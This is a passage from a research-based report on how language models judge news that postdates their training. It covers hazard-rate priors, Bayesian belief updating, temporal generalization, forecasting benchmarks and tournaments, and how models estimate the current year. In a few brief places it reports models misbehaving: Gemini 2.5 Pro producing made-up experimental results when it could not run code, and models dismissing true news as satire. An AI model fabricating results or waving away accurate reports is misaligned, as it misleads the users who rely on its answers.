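In *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, Burke (2011) used the same dataset to count how often a country loses its leader within a given year, which is closer to what a model needs. Across 160 countries from 1963 to 2001, this happened in 773 of 4,742 country-years, or 16%. At that rate, about 23% of leaders would be gone after 18 months, and a report of a leader's departure with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the probability that the leader had left to about 94%. Burke excluded natural deaths and removals by foreign states, so the count would not include Maduro's capture.

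The average combines political systems with very different rates. Democracies had about three changes of leader per decade and autocracies about one. Over 18 months, those rates imply priors of roughly 36% and 14%. A model could refine these priors with facts it already has, such as an approaching election or a term limit, both of which made an exit more likely in Burke's data.

Alliances last longer than leaders. In Leeds and Savun's sample, the alliances that ended had lasted 9.3 years on average, which implies a hazard rate of at most 0.11 a year. The true rate is lower because the average excludes 44 alliances with no recorded ending. Also, 75 of the 260 endings were renegotiations, in which the two states replaced one military agreement with another and remained partners. Excluding renegotiations, the rate is below 0.08.

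The illustrative rate of 0.25 is therefore too high for a typical alliance, but the argument still holds at a lower rate. A rate of 0.11 gives a prior of about 15% after 18 months and a posterior of about 90%, far above the 34% that a frozen prior produced. These figures come from pacts between two states and may not suit large organisations such as the CSTO. Treaty records could supply other rates. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* analysed the duration of 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012.

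The formula above assumes that the hazard rate stays constant, which is a simplification. With a constant rate, a mean of 1,523 days would imply a median of about 1,056, but the median in the leaders' dataset was only 729. Many leaders left quickly and a few stayed for decades. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, found a similar pattern in the histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and in simulated medical records. In almost every group of facts, a value that had already lasted a long time was less likely to change soon.

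Mixing short-lived facts with long-lived ones also produces this pattern, even if no single fact becomes more likely to last as it ages, because the short-lived ones disappear first. Burke's results for leaders fit that explanation. After accounting for differences between countries and for factors such as age and elections, Burke found that years already spent in office had no significant effect on a leader's chance of leaving.

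When Karhade ranked stored facts using one rate of decay for all of them, the results were 18 times worse than when he ignored age. A model that learned only that facts go out of date might doubt which city is a country's capital as readily as who coaches a football team. *HALO* (2025) instead estimates how long a fact lasts from the average interval between its recorded changes. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) used another model's predictions of how long each fact would last to lower confidence in older answers. This brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy and worked better than lowering confidence in every answer by the same amount.

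### Do models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

The calculations would explain little if language models didn't literally have priors. Researchers can check whether they do, because Bayes' rule specifies how much a given piece of evidence should change a given belief.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, using models that had only been pretrained. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or with William Shakespeare, before and after adding a sentence about preferring social observers. They also measured how likely the model was to produce that sentence after each author's name. This gave them the model's own likelihood ratio, which determines how large a change Bayes' rule required.

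Across 6,460 such comparisons, the models usually moved in the right direction but not far enough. The ten models with published figures moved in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time. On a logarithmic scale, the models moved only 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit the rule required. Larger models generally came closer to following the rule.

If the best of these figures applied to news reports, a likelihood ratio of 50 would have the effect of a ratio of about 6.6. The posterior would drop from 34% to about 6% with the frozen prior of 1%. With the prior of 31%, it would drop from 96% to 75%, and the model would still accept the report. Weak updating therefore does the most harm when the prior is already too low. The shortfall was also larger when the added text was less likely, so models would update even less on surprising news. But the study measured the probability of short phrases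 in models of up to about 15 billion weights, so its results may not carry over to today's chatbots.

People show the same tendency. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who were learning how accurate an AI system was moved their estimates in the right direction but only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Later studies found that some models change their beliefs too little in response to new evidence and others too much. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B changed its beliefs by about the right amount early in repeated games, but by too little as the games went on. Models in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) overreacted to new data and largely abandoned their initial beliefs after the first round. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model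 with a strong prior read experimental evidence and then gave a probability of 0.51, as if it had started with no opinion. Combining the prior and the evidence explicitly by Bayes' rule gave 0.74.

These results contradict the claim that models generally keep the beliefs they learned in training. The kind of evidence may explain the difference. A model has little reason to doubt laboratory measurements it is given, but a news report that contradicts its memory can look like misinformation. If so, the premise that the model explains away the supporting evidence matters more than a general reluctance to change.

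Even suitable evidence does not always have the right effect. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and found that supporting evidence raised the models' confidence in their answers, as it should. But irrelevant text, which should have had no effect, lowered GPT-4o's average confidence on science questions from 0.93 to 0.86, and conflicting evidence had inconsistent effects.

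Reasoning at length can strengthen an initial opinion without any new evidence. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change, because it should already account for any foreseeable change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, step-by-step reasoning tended to push beliefs further in the direction they already leaned. The effect was small for forecasts. A starting probability higher by 0.5 predicted an extra rise of about 0.02 per step. These steps could add up over a long chain of reasoning and might contribute to confident denials like ChatGPT's.

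Newer models can do the arithmetic very well. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) created fictional protein families and gave models the prior probability of each family and how likely each experimental result was. The models' answers soon drifted far from the correct probabilities without reasoning, but recent open models got them almost exactly right with reasoning switched on. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced made-up results when it couldn't run code, but came close to the correct answer when it could.

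When models like these reject a report, the cause is more likely to be a bad prior or a misjudged source than an inability to apply Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues supplied both the prior and the likelihoods, but a model reading the news has to provide its own. The experiment also did not require the models to estimate how much might have changed since their training text ended.

The same study suggests that a model has no single stored prior for each claim. When the researchers asked for the probabilities of related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule tested. Asking for all the probabilities in one chat cut the failures to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, a smaller Google model. The same model can therefore start from a different plausibility prior when the question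 or the surrounding text changes.

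## How well models cope with the world after their training data ends

A model has to judge news against its own prior expectations, which should allow for whatever may have changed since its training text ended. Researchers study temporal generalization, which is how well a model trained on text up to one date performs on later text and events.

How well a model copes with the world after its training data ends can be measured in three different ways. Suppose a model's training text ends in January 2026, when Paul Meyer is mayor of an invented town. Researchers can give it a newspaper article from June and measure how well it predicts each word, including the name of the new mayor, Grace Osei. They can ask it who the mayor is and mark "Meyer" as wrong. Or they can ask it how likely Osei is to win the next election. A model that has never seen Osei's name will do badly on the first two tests,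 but it may do well on the third if its input includes a few recent articles.

Pęzik's test, which used questions about news events to find the breaks in models' knowledge, is of the second kind. The oldest results come from the first kind of test, and the strongest recent ones from the third.

### Predicting newer text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in the dates of their training text. One model in each pair learned from documents up to September 2017. The other, the control, learned from the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They then measured both models' perplexity on the same 24,000 documents from those two years. They needed the control because some months have longer articles, which raise any model's perplexity.

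| Test documents | Control | Text up to 2017 only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 8% |

On all three collections, the difference between the older model and the control grew as the test documents got further from 2017. The percentages also depend on how much of the control's training text came from the test period, so they do not show a fixed rate at which models become outdated. That share was 35% in the larger news collection and 6% in the smaller one, which gave the control a greater advantage in the larger collection.

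The older model's performance deteriorated fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. It did badly on politicians whose positions changed during the test period, such as Jair Bolsonaro and Mike Pompeo. The researchers also identified 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, including "Ardern", the surname of New Zealand's prime minister from late 2017. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 for all words.

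The first time one of the new words appeared in an article, perplexity was about 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the text available to the model, and above 2,700 if it wasn't. Even an outdated model can therefore pick up a new name from its input. But a model can predict that an article will mention Ardern again without treating what the article says about her as true.

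Larger models got worse at the same rate as smaller ones on text written after their training data ended. A model trained on recent text could outperform one 60% larger that was not.

Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues found a similar decline on Twitter in *TimeLMs* (2022). They trained a model on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019 and updated it every three months with 4.2 million more. They tested each version by hiding one word of a tweet at a time and measuring how well the model predicted it. Scores worsened by almost 10% after a year. The version trained on tweets up to March 2020 did 13.68% worse on tweets from the last quarter of 2021 than on tweets from the first quarter of 2020.

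This design has no control model, so the older version might have done worse on the later tweets only because they were harder. The version trained on tweets from the whole period, which serves as a rough check, scored almost the same on both quarters (4.467 and 4.463). This suggests that most of the older version's decline came from its age.

How quickly a model appears to become outdated also depends on whether new text covers recent events. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Your LLM Outdated?* that models got progressively worse at predicting recent BBC news but held steady on recent Wikipedia text. When they had GPT-4o classify about 500 samples from the two sources, it labelled 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical and 92% of the BBC text as recent. A new page about the history of India, for example, is easy for an older model to predict because it covers events from before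 the model's training data ended.

### Projecting a model forward

If a model's weights shift in a regular way as developers update it, one could perhaps continue the movement and get next year's model without next year's text. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea under strict conditions. They had a series of versions of the same model, each trained further on the next month's or year's data. From these they had to construct a model for the future, without any future data. They tried three main methods:

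- Averaging takes a weighted average of the past versions, either equally or with more weight on recent ones.
- Downscaling multiplies every weight in the latest version by a number α between 0 and 1. The weights had grown larger with repeated training, and the researchers suspected that this tied the model too closely to the present.
- Extrapolation extends the last change. If θ₁ is the previous version and θ₂ the latest, the new model is θ₂ + α(θ₂ − θ₁), so α = 1 repeats the last step in full.

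To choose α fairly, the researchers used the value that would have worked best on the data that had just arrived. They compared the results with simply keeping the latest version unchanged. The tests covered predicting and summarising news over the following 12 months, tagging news stories, sorting scientific papers, classifying land use from satellite images, and guessing gender from yearbook photographs.

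No method consistently beat the latest version. Averaging usually made the results worse, probably because the older versions brought back outdated patterns. Downscaling helped slightly with news text but gave poor results on the other four tasks. Extrapolation consistently did worse than the latest version. To find out why, the researchers broke their own rule and tuned α on future summarisation data. The best value was frequently below one and sometimes negative, which meant the model should have moved backwards. Two other variants, which learned a typical change from the whole series of versions, also failed to beat the latest one.

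Researchers had reported success at extrapolation with an earlier method called Time Vectors. Madaan and colleagues point out that the method used unlabelled text from the future period and tuned its settings on future examples, neither of which a developer would have.

The models in these tests were small, with 70 to 770 million weights, and the tasks did not ask about particular offices or alliances. But there is reason to expect the same result for relational beliefs. Asked who holds an office, one version of a model may answer "Ruiz" and the next "Meyer". If Meyer's successor is Osei, that name can't be worked out from the difference between the two versions and has to come from another source.

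Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends on stating assumptions about how the world changes, since without them the future could be arbitrarily different. One such assumption is a hazard rate, such as the chance that a sitting mayor leaves office in a given year. A model can use it to estimate whether the mayor named in its training data is still in office, but not to identify a successor.

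### Forecasting a war from dated news

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the opening of the conflict to test five models whose training data ended before the war began: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5.

The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they collected news articles timestamped from 1 February up to that moment. They listed the newest first, with each article's date, time and source, and dropped the oldest once the text reached 480,000 characters. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers deliberately left in repetition and conflicting reports. They asked each model to analyse the situation and give a probability.

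The score is one minus the average distance between the model's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% every time would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

| Subject | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | Will gas prices rise significantly after Qatar halts production? | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
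| Escalation and alliances | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
| Leadership and political signals | 7 | Will Iran begin to seek a ceasefire? | 0.67 |

The models were good at tracing economic consequences. When Qatar stopped producing liquefied natural gas, GPT-5.4 reasoned that Asian and European buyers would bid against each other and that poorer countries in Asia would run short first. Claude pointed out that insurers could in practice close the Strait of Hormuz by refusing to cover ships.

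The models also handled the formal side of alliances well. Claude and GPT-5.4 both distinguished NATO from its individual members and noted that its collective defence clause applies to an attack on a member. Their older knowledge was still useful here because the treaty's terms had not changed since the models were trained.

The choices of individual governments were harder to predict. Gemini gave a much higher probability than Claude or GPT-5.4 that the United Kingdom would join the war directly, citing opposition politicians who demanded it. The other two gave more weight to Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes. The models scored worst at one of the three moments dated 3 March, when nine countries were involved and Israeli troops had entered Lebanon. They all predicted that the war would probably spread further, and they averaged 0.55 on the three questions for that moment.

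Those three questions account for much of the difference between subjects. Without them, the average for escalation and alliances would be 0.71. The outcomes were also provisional, because the researchers waited at least a week and then counted anything that had not happened by the time of writing as a no. All 42 questions concern one war, so an early ceasefire would have changed many of the answers together.

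The scoring rule is also flawed because it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who gives 100% can expect 0.70. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn against ranking the models by their scores.

Although the study was not designed to measure it, the models' response to a change of leader in Iran may be its most telling result about outdated beliefs. The articles reported that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was dead and that Mojtaba Khamenei had succeeded him. This contradicted what every model had learned about who led Iran, yet in the replies the paper quotes, the models treat both events as facts. Only weeks earlier, Gemini 3.0 Pro had described accurate search results about a second Trump term as a sign of satire.

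Several things could explain the contrast. A large set of articles that agree on the main events is much stronger evidence than a handful of search results. The prompt also described the material as publicly available information, which lends it credibility, and the models were different. The study did not vary any of these factors, so its results don't show which made the models accept the news.

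### Which subjects are hardest?

A second study ranks the subjects in almost the opposite order. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from prediction markets, dated January to July 2025. The models could not search. They first answered with only the question and the date it was posed, then again with up to ten news snippets from before that date. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

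| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 76–84% |
| Politics | 64–72% | 64–72% |
| Technology | 64–72% | 48–68% |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 40–56% |
| Sports | 48–60% | 56–64% |
| Finance | 40–56% | 52–68% |

Here models did best on geopolitics and worst on finance, whereas in the war study they did best on economics. This is at least partly because the questions differed. It is easier to reason about whether gas prices will rise after a major producer shuts down than about whether a share index will be above a particular figure on a particular day, which Karkar and Chopra asked in one question and which is close to a coin toss.

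Geopolitical questions on prediction markets often ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, and it usually doesn't. On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 70% of yes-or-no questions end in no, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A model can therefore score well by expecting nothing to change, but this habit fails in a week when a war breaks out.

Each subject had only 25 questions, so a fall from 84% to 80% means one fewer correct answer. The accuracy figures are still more reliable than the study's confidence figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions but had a Brier score, the average squared distance between probability and outcome, of 0.40. If its probabilities had always been on the same side of 50% as its yes-or-no answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in its answer instead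 of the probability of a yes, which the scoring required.

### Slow and hasty revision

News made some forecasts worse because the models overinterpreted it. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model answered no, citing precedent and political friction. Given headlines in which such a rise was "likely", it switched to yes and was wrong. Karkar and Chopra repeatedly found models making this kind of mistake, treating rumours as decisions and recent movements as trends.

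*EvolveCast*, a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, points to the opposite fault. It examined how models revise a forecast when new evidence arrives. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the revisions were typically too cautious and also inconsistent. This resembles the result for models with pretraining alone, which updated less than half as much as Bayes' rule required.

The forecasts of how the Iran war would end are consistent with slow revision. In the first phase, Claude expected intense fighting and then the framework of a ceasefire within two to eight weeks. By 6 March it expected a formal framework in six to 12 weeks. The other models also moved from predicting a quick settlement towards predicting a long stalemate. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction has usually started too far from the right answer, though one war isn't enough to establish a general rule.

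The same model can overreact to some reports and underreact to others. The word "likely" in a headline directly suggests an answer, but the model has to infer how a minister's cancelled visit bears on the question. A model that follows wording more than implications would give the headline too much weight and the cancelled visit too little.

### How later information gets into the tests

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, so researchers often backtest instead. They pick a past date, ask about events after it, and try to limit the model to information available by that date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong.

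A backtest uses only questions that have already been settled, and this sometimes reveals the answer. For example, if a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known benchmark, and at least 10% in another, were easy for this kind of reason. If a tenth of the questions are this easy, a forecaster who gets all of them and 60% of the rest right scores 64%.

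Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events tend to be about things that happened, because newspapers report these far more often than things that didn't. Even weak classifiers could exploit such patterns to correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one benchmark.

Search engines also leak later information into date-restricted results. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Websites update pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date acquired that meaning only in 2021.

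The war study tried hard to avoid this problem, but one of its quotations suggests it may not have entirely succeeded. In a reply for 28 February, Claude discusses "the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei", which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Claude may have been reacting to early speculation about the succession. But an outlet could also have updated an article before the researchers collected it, because they selected articles by publication time and fetched some of the full texts from the web.

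A model's knowledge of a subject can end well before or after the cutoff date its developer gives. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, GPT-4o replied that it had no record of a meeting, in line with its stated cutoff of October. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The case is not conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. Still, it shows that a model's denial of knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

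*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), cited by Li and colleagues, found that models told to act as if they don't know an outcome do not reliably behave like models that really don't know it.

Where researchers draw the line between earlier and later events can also create an apparent decline. Zhu and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about events, such as which range a president's approval rating would fall into, and divided the questions at each model's release. GPT-4o averaged 62% on the earlier questions and 39% on those from July and August 2024. But many of the earlier events were in its training text, so the 62% reflects memory as well as forecasting. They also found that newer and stronger models tended to decline faster. This may be because those models remembered more of the earlier answers, so their scores had further to fall.

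Most of these leaks inflate the model's scores. They are a more serious problem for the study of outdated beliefs, because a model that has already picked up the new office holder's name has no outdated belief to overcome. A test with such leaks may therefore make a model appear to cope well with change when it already had the new information.

### Live tournaments

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots, most of them built by outside teams and hobbyists, answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It then compared the team of professionals with a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

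When a question resolves yes, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to yes and p is the probability the professionals gave. A negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03. On a yes-or-no question, this is like giving 57% to an outcome that happened when the professionals gave it 70%.

By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the latest season, roughly the difference between 69.8% and 70%. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

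*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, still had a better Brier score than the best language model, at 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that comparison, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. But some ForecastBench questions include a market price, so a good score can partly reflect other people's judgment. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown and that none demonstrably beat it.

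In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he doubted language models could compete with the best people on social and political questions, and that he now thinks they are close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the public leaderboard he cites, for the summer Metaculus Cup, had a bot in first place on 20 August.

### Good forecasts from outdated models

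The models inside these bots had training cutoffs, so each began with some outdated beliefs about who held which office. The bots still matched professional forecasters who had followed the news, so such beliefs do not generally spoil a model's judgment.

If the bot team had often dismissed true reports, its scores would have shown it. Suppose it had done so once, giving 2% to an outcome that the professionals put at 60%, and the outcome then occurred. That question alone would have scored about −340 and lowered the average over 99 questions by 3.4 points, more than the whole gap in the spring.

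However, several features of the tournaments protect a bot from its own outdated beliefs. The prompt that Metaculus gave its in-house bots includes today's date and a summary of recent news. Each of these bots usually forecasts five times and combines the answers, and the team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of ten bots' forecasts. If a bot dismissed the news as satire in one run, that answer would barely affect the result, whereas a chatbot user gets the answer from a single run.

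The questions also contain current information. One asked whether Anthropic would be "a designated supply chain risk" on 1 May 2026. Metaculus supplies a paragraph of background with each question, so a bot rarely has to work out the current situation from memory.

This may be why search made less difference than one might expect. Metaculus ran 11 bots that all used the model DeepSeek-R1 but gathered information in different ways. The bot that used Metaculus's standard news service averaged 3.23 points, and its margin of error overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. This suggests that the question, background and date already gave the bots some of the recent information they needed, though the comparison is too noisy to show that search is useless.

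Tournaments also ask about future changes, whereas ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro concerned a change that had already happened. A bot can estimate the chance that a government will fall by May without deciding whether an article about its present leader is genuine. Tournament scores don't measure how often a bot doubts a true article before reaching a sensible estimate.

The narrower claim that survives is that an outdated belief causes errors when nothing in the input establishes the current state of the relation, or when the model rejects the input that does. The same prompt for the Metaculus bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound when a current news summary appears above it. In a chat without search, a model that followed it would put extra weight on whoever held office when its training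 text ended.

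## What year a model takes it to be

To turn a hazard rate into a probability, a model also has to estimate how much time has passed since its training text ended. In the earlier alliance example, a gap of 18 months gave a prior of 31%, which the report raised to 96%. If the model assumes that only one month has passed, the prior is 2%, and the same report raises it to only 51%. If it assumes that no time has passed, the prior is zero, and no report can raise it.

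A wrong date also makes good evidence look unreliable. An article dated May 2026 is unremarkable in December 2026, but if a model assumes the year is 2024, the article has a future date, and one explanation is that somebody invented it. The mistake lowers both the prior probability of the reported claim and the apparent reliability of the source.

A model has no clock, so when its input contains no date, it can only estimate the year from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this assumed year in two ways and found that changing the result of one measure usually doesn't change the other.

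### The year implied by verb tense

People writing in 2023 would normally continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will". Models trained on such text reproduce the pattern. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" for each year in a range and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The associative current year is the first year y for which

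P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

The definition groups the present tense with the future because English often uses the present for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs accounted for over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so other continuations hardly affect the result. The change of tense also appeared with different wording, including sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

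Across 13 base models, which had only been pretrained, the associative year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was exactly right for four models, one year off for seven and two years off for two. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, which had a cutoff in December 2023 but switched tense at January 2029.

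These are good estimates of a cutoff, but some relational beliefs can become outdated within ten months. An office with a hazard rate of 0.25 per year has a 19% chance of changing hands in 0.85 years. Of the nine models that made an error, eight placed the present too early, which would lead them to underestimate how much had changed.

A model's associative year stays near its training cutoff, even when people use the model 18 months later. That closeness matters more than the error. If the model judged news as though its associative year were the current year, it would allow almost no time for its beliefs to become outdated, and its prior would stay as it was at the cutoff.

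Ai2 publishes the training data of its OLMo2 models, so the researchers could search it for the source of the associative year. The models were pretrained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B model (one billion weights) and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B model. The researchers also counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the two collections. When they applied the definition of the associative year to the counts of exact matches for "In [year] there", they got 2020 for the first collection and 2024 for the second. The models' associative years stayed about the same through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the later training stages.

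### Swapping one year for another inside the model

The counts show that the model's tense follows the tense in its training text. To find out how the model computes tense, the researchers intervened while OLMo2-7B was running. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every piece of the text. The researchers searched those numbers for a single direction, in effect one adjustable quantity, that carried information about the year.

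They ran the model on two prompts with different years, for example one that called for the past tense and one that called for the future. They then copied the value of the quantity from the second run into the first and checked whether the predicted verb changed to match. They found a direction that worked at the last digits of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22.

Choosing a direction at random gave the expected tense in 14% of pairs, which is the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway. The search found nothing usable in a copy of the model with random weights. Copying from prompts such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed. But in the early layers, copying from a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945" succeeded more than 90% of the time, so the quantity seems to represent any number that looks like a year there.

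Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to the way models recall facts. The model treats the year as the subject of a fact and the tense as a property stored with that subject, much as it might recall "France" from "Paris". On this account, the model looks up a tense for the digits it has read, which is a much narrower ability than knowing what year it is.

Another experiment supports the narrow reading. The researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The past tense dominated in the OLMo2 models for all 29 events, including those still to come. If the models had linked the Milan and Cortina games to 2026, which is after their cutoff, they should have favored the present or future tense for that prompt. A model can therefore place the number 2026 in the future without doing the same for an event in 2026.

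### The year a model states when asked

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" or a request for a story that starts with the current year. Base models are bad at naming the year. After pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned an average probability of 6% to the year it chose. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 every time and gave that year a probability of 60%. Later training stages hardly changed the answer.

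The improvement could have come from learning to answer questions, which SFT teaches, or from the years in the example answers, of which 2023 is the most common. The researchers separated these causes by repeating SFT on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but it was 2021, with a probability of 19%. When they shifted every year in the examples by the same amount, such as 200 years into the future, the stated year shifted by that amount too, to within one year. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the model's answers consistent with one another, and the years in the examples determine which year it states.

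A model's statements about dates can come from the examples it learned to imitate, regardless of what its other training text covered. This may explain odd self-reports, such as gpt-oss-120b giving September 2021 as its cutoff when OpenAI gives a date in 2024. OpenAI has not published the examples used for gpt-oss, so this explanation is a guess.

The researchers also looked for the computation that produces the stated year. They switched off parts of OLMo2-7B in turn, five layers at a time, while it answered four kinds of prompt, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The parts that mattered varied with the kind of prompt. The first word often had the largest effect, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the start of a prompt.

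Failing to find a common pathway is weaker evidence than finding two separate ones, because the stated year may have a mechanism that this method can't detect. The attempts to change each year are a better test.

### Telling the model that it is another year

Operators often state the date in the system prompt, so van Adrichem and colleagues tested system prompts giving each year from 1900 to 2250. They used a version of OLMo2-1B whose SFT examples had included a system prompt giving the year. It stated the prompt's year correctly in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its associative year matched the prompt in only 1.7%. A version without that training stated the correct year in 50.7% of cases, and its associative year matched in 1.4%.

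The second method was SFT on the examples with shifted years. The third was weight editing, which directly changes a small part of the weights to alter a particular association. The researchers edited the stated year and the link between years and tenses separately. Each cell in the table gives the year the model stated, followed by the year its verb tense implied.

| Target year | Year in the system prompt | SFT with shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tense |
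|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The two weight edits are the strongest evidence that the model represents the years separately. For all eight target years tested, editing the model's stated year left the year implied by its tense unchanged, between 2020 and 2023. Editing the tense moved the associative year to within six years of the target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. If both answers depended on one stored date, at least one of these edits should have changed both.

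After supervised fine-tuning on examples with shifted years, the associative year matched the target exactly in only one of eight models, though it came within a year of the 2041 target and reached 2050 for the 2058 target. It hardly moved when the target was in the past or was 2223. Fine-tuning can therefore move the associative year forward by a couple of decades, but this required changing every year in the training examples.

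The 1.7% needs some interpretation, because most of the 351 targets are years that no operator would put in a prompt. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said. Only 12 targets lie in that range, and 1.7% of 351 is six, so the tense matched about half of the targets it could have matched. Some of those matches may be years that the model would have implied anyway. But the table shows that the associative year did shift to 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, though it was only 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. Prompting clearly fails for distant years. The result is much less clear for a date a year or two after the cutoff, which is the case that matters most in practice.

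The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine other models, with uneven results. The table shows four of them, along with OLMo2-7B.

| Model | Stated year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size doesn't predict how well a model does on tense. Qwen 3.5 27B did best, with 53.3%, but the 9B version scored 1.1%, less than the 2B version's 36.2%. A small Gemma model matched more often on tense (39.9%) than on the stated year (23.1%). The gap between the two years is therefore common but not universal, and its size in one model is a poor guide to its size in another.

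### Which year do a model's facts belong to?

One test by van Adrichem and colleagues comes closer to measuring beliefs about offices than verb tense or a stated year does. It covers 18 facts that change regularly, including the most recent US president, British prime minister and German chancellor. The researchers asked the OLMo2 models for each fact in three wordings and worked out the years in which the answer would have been right. If a model named Boris Johnson as the most recent prime minister, for example, its answer would have been right between 2019 and 2022.

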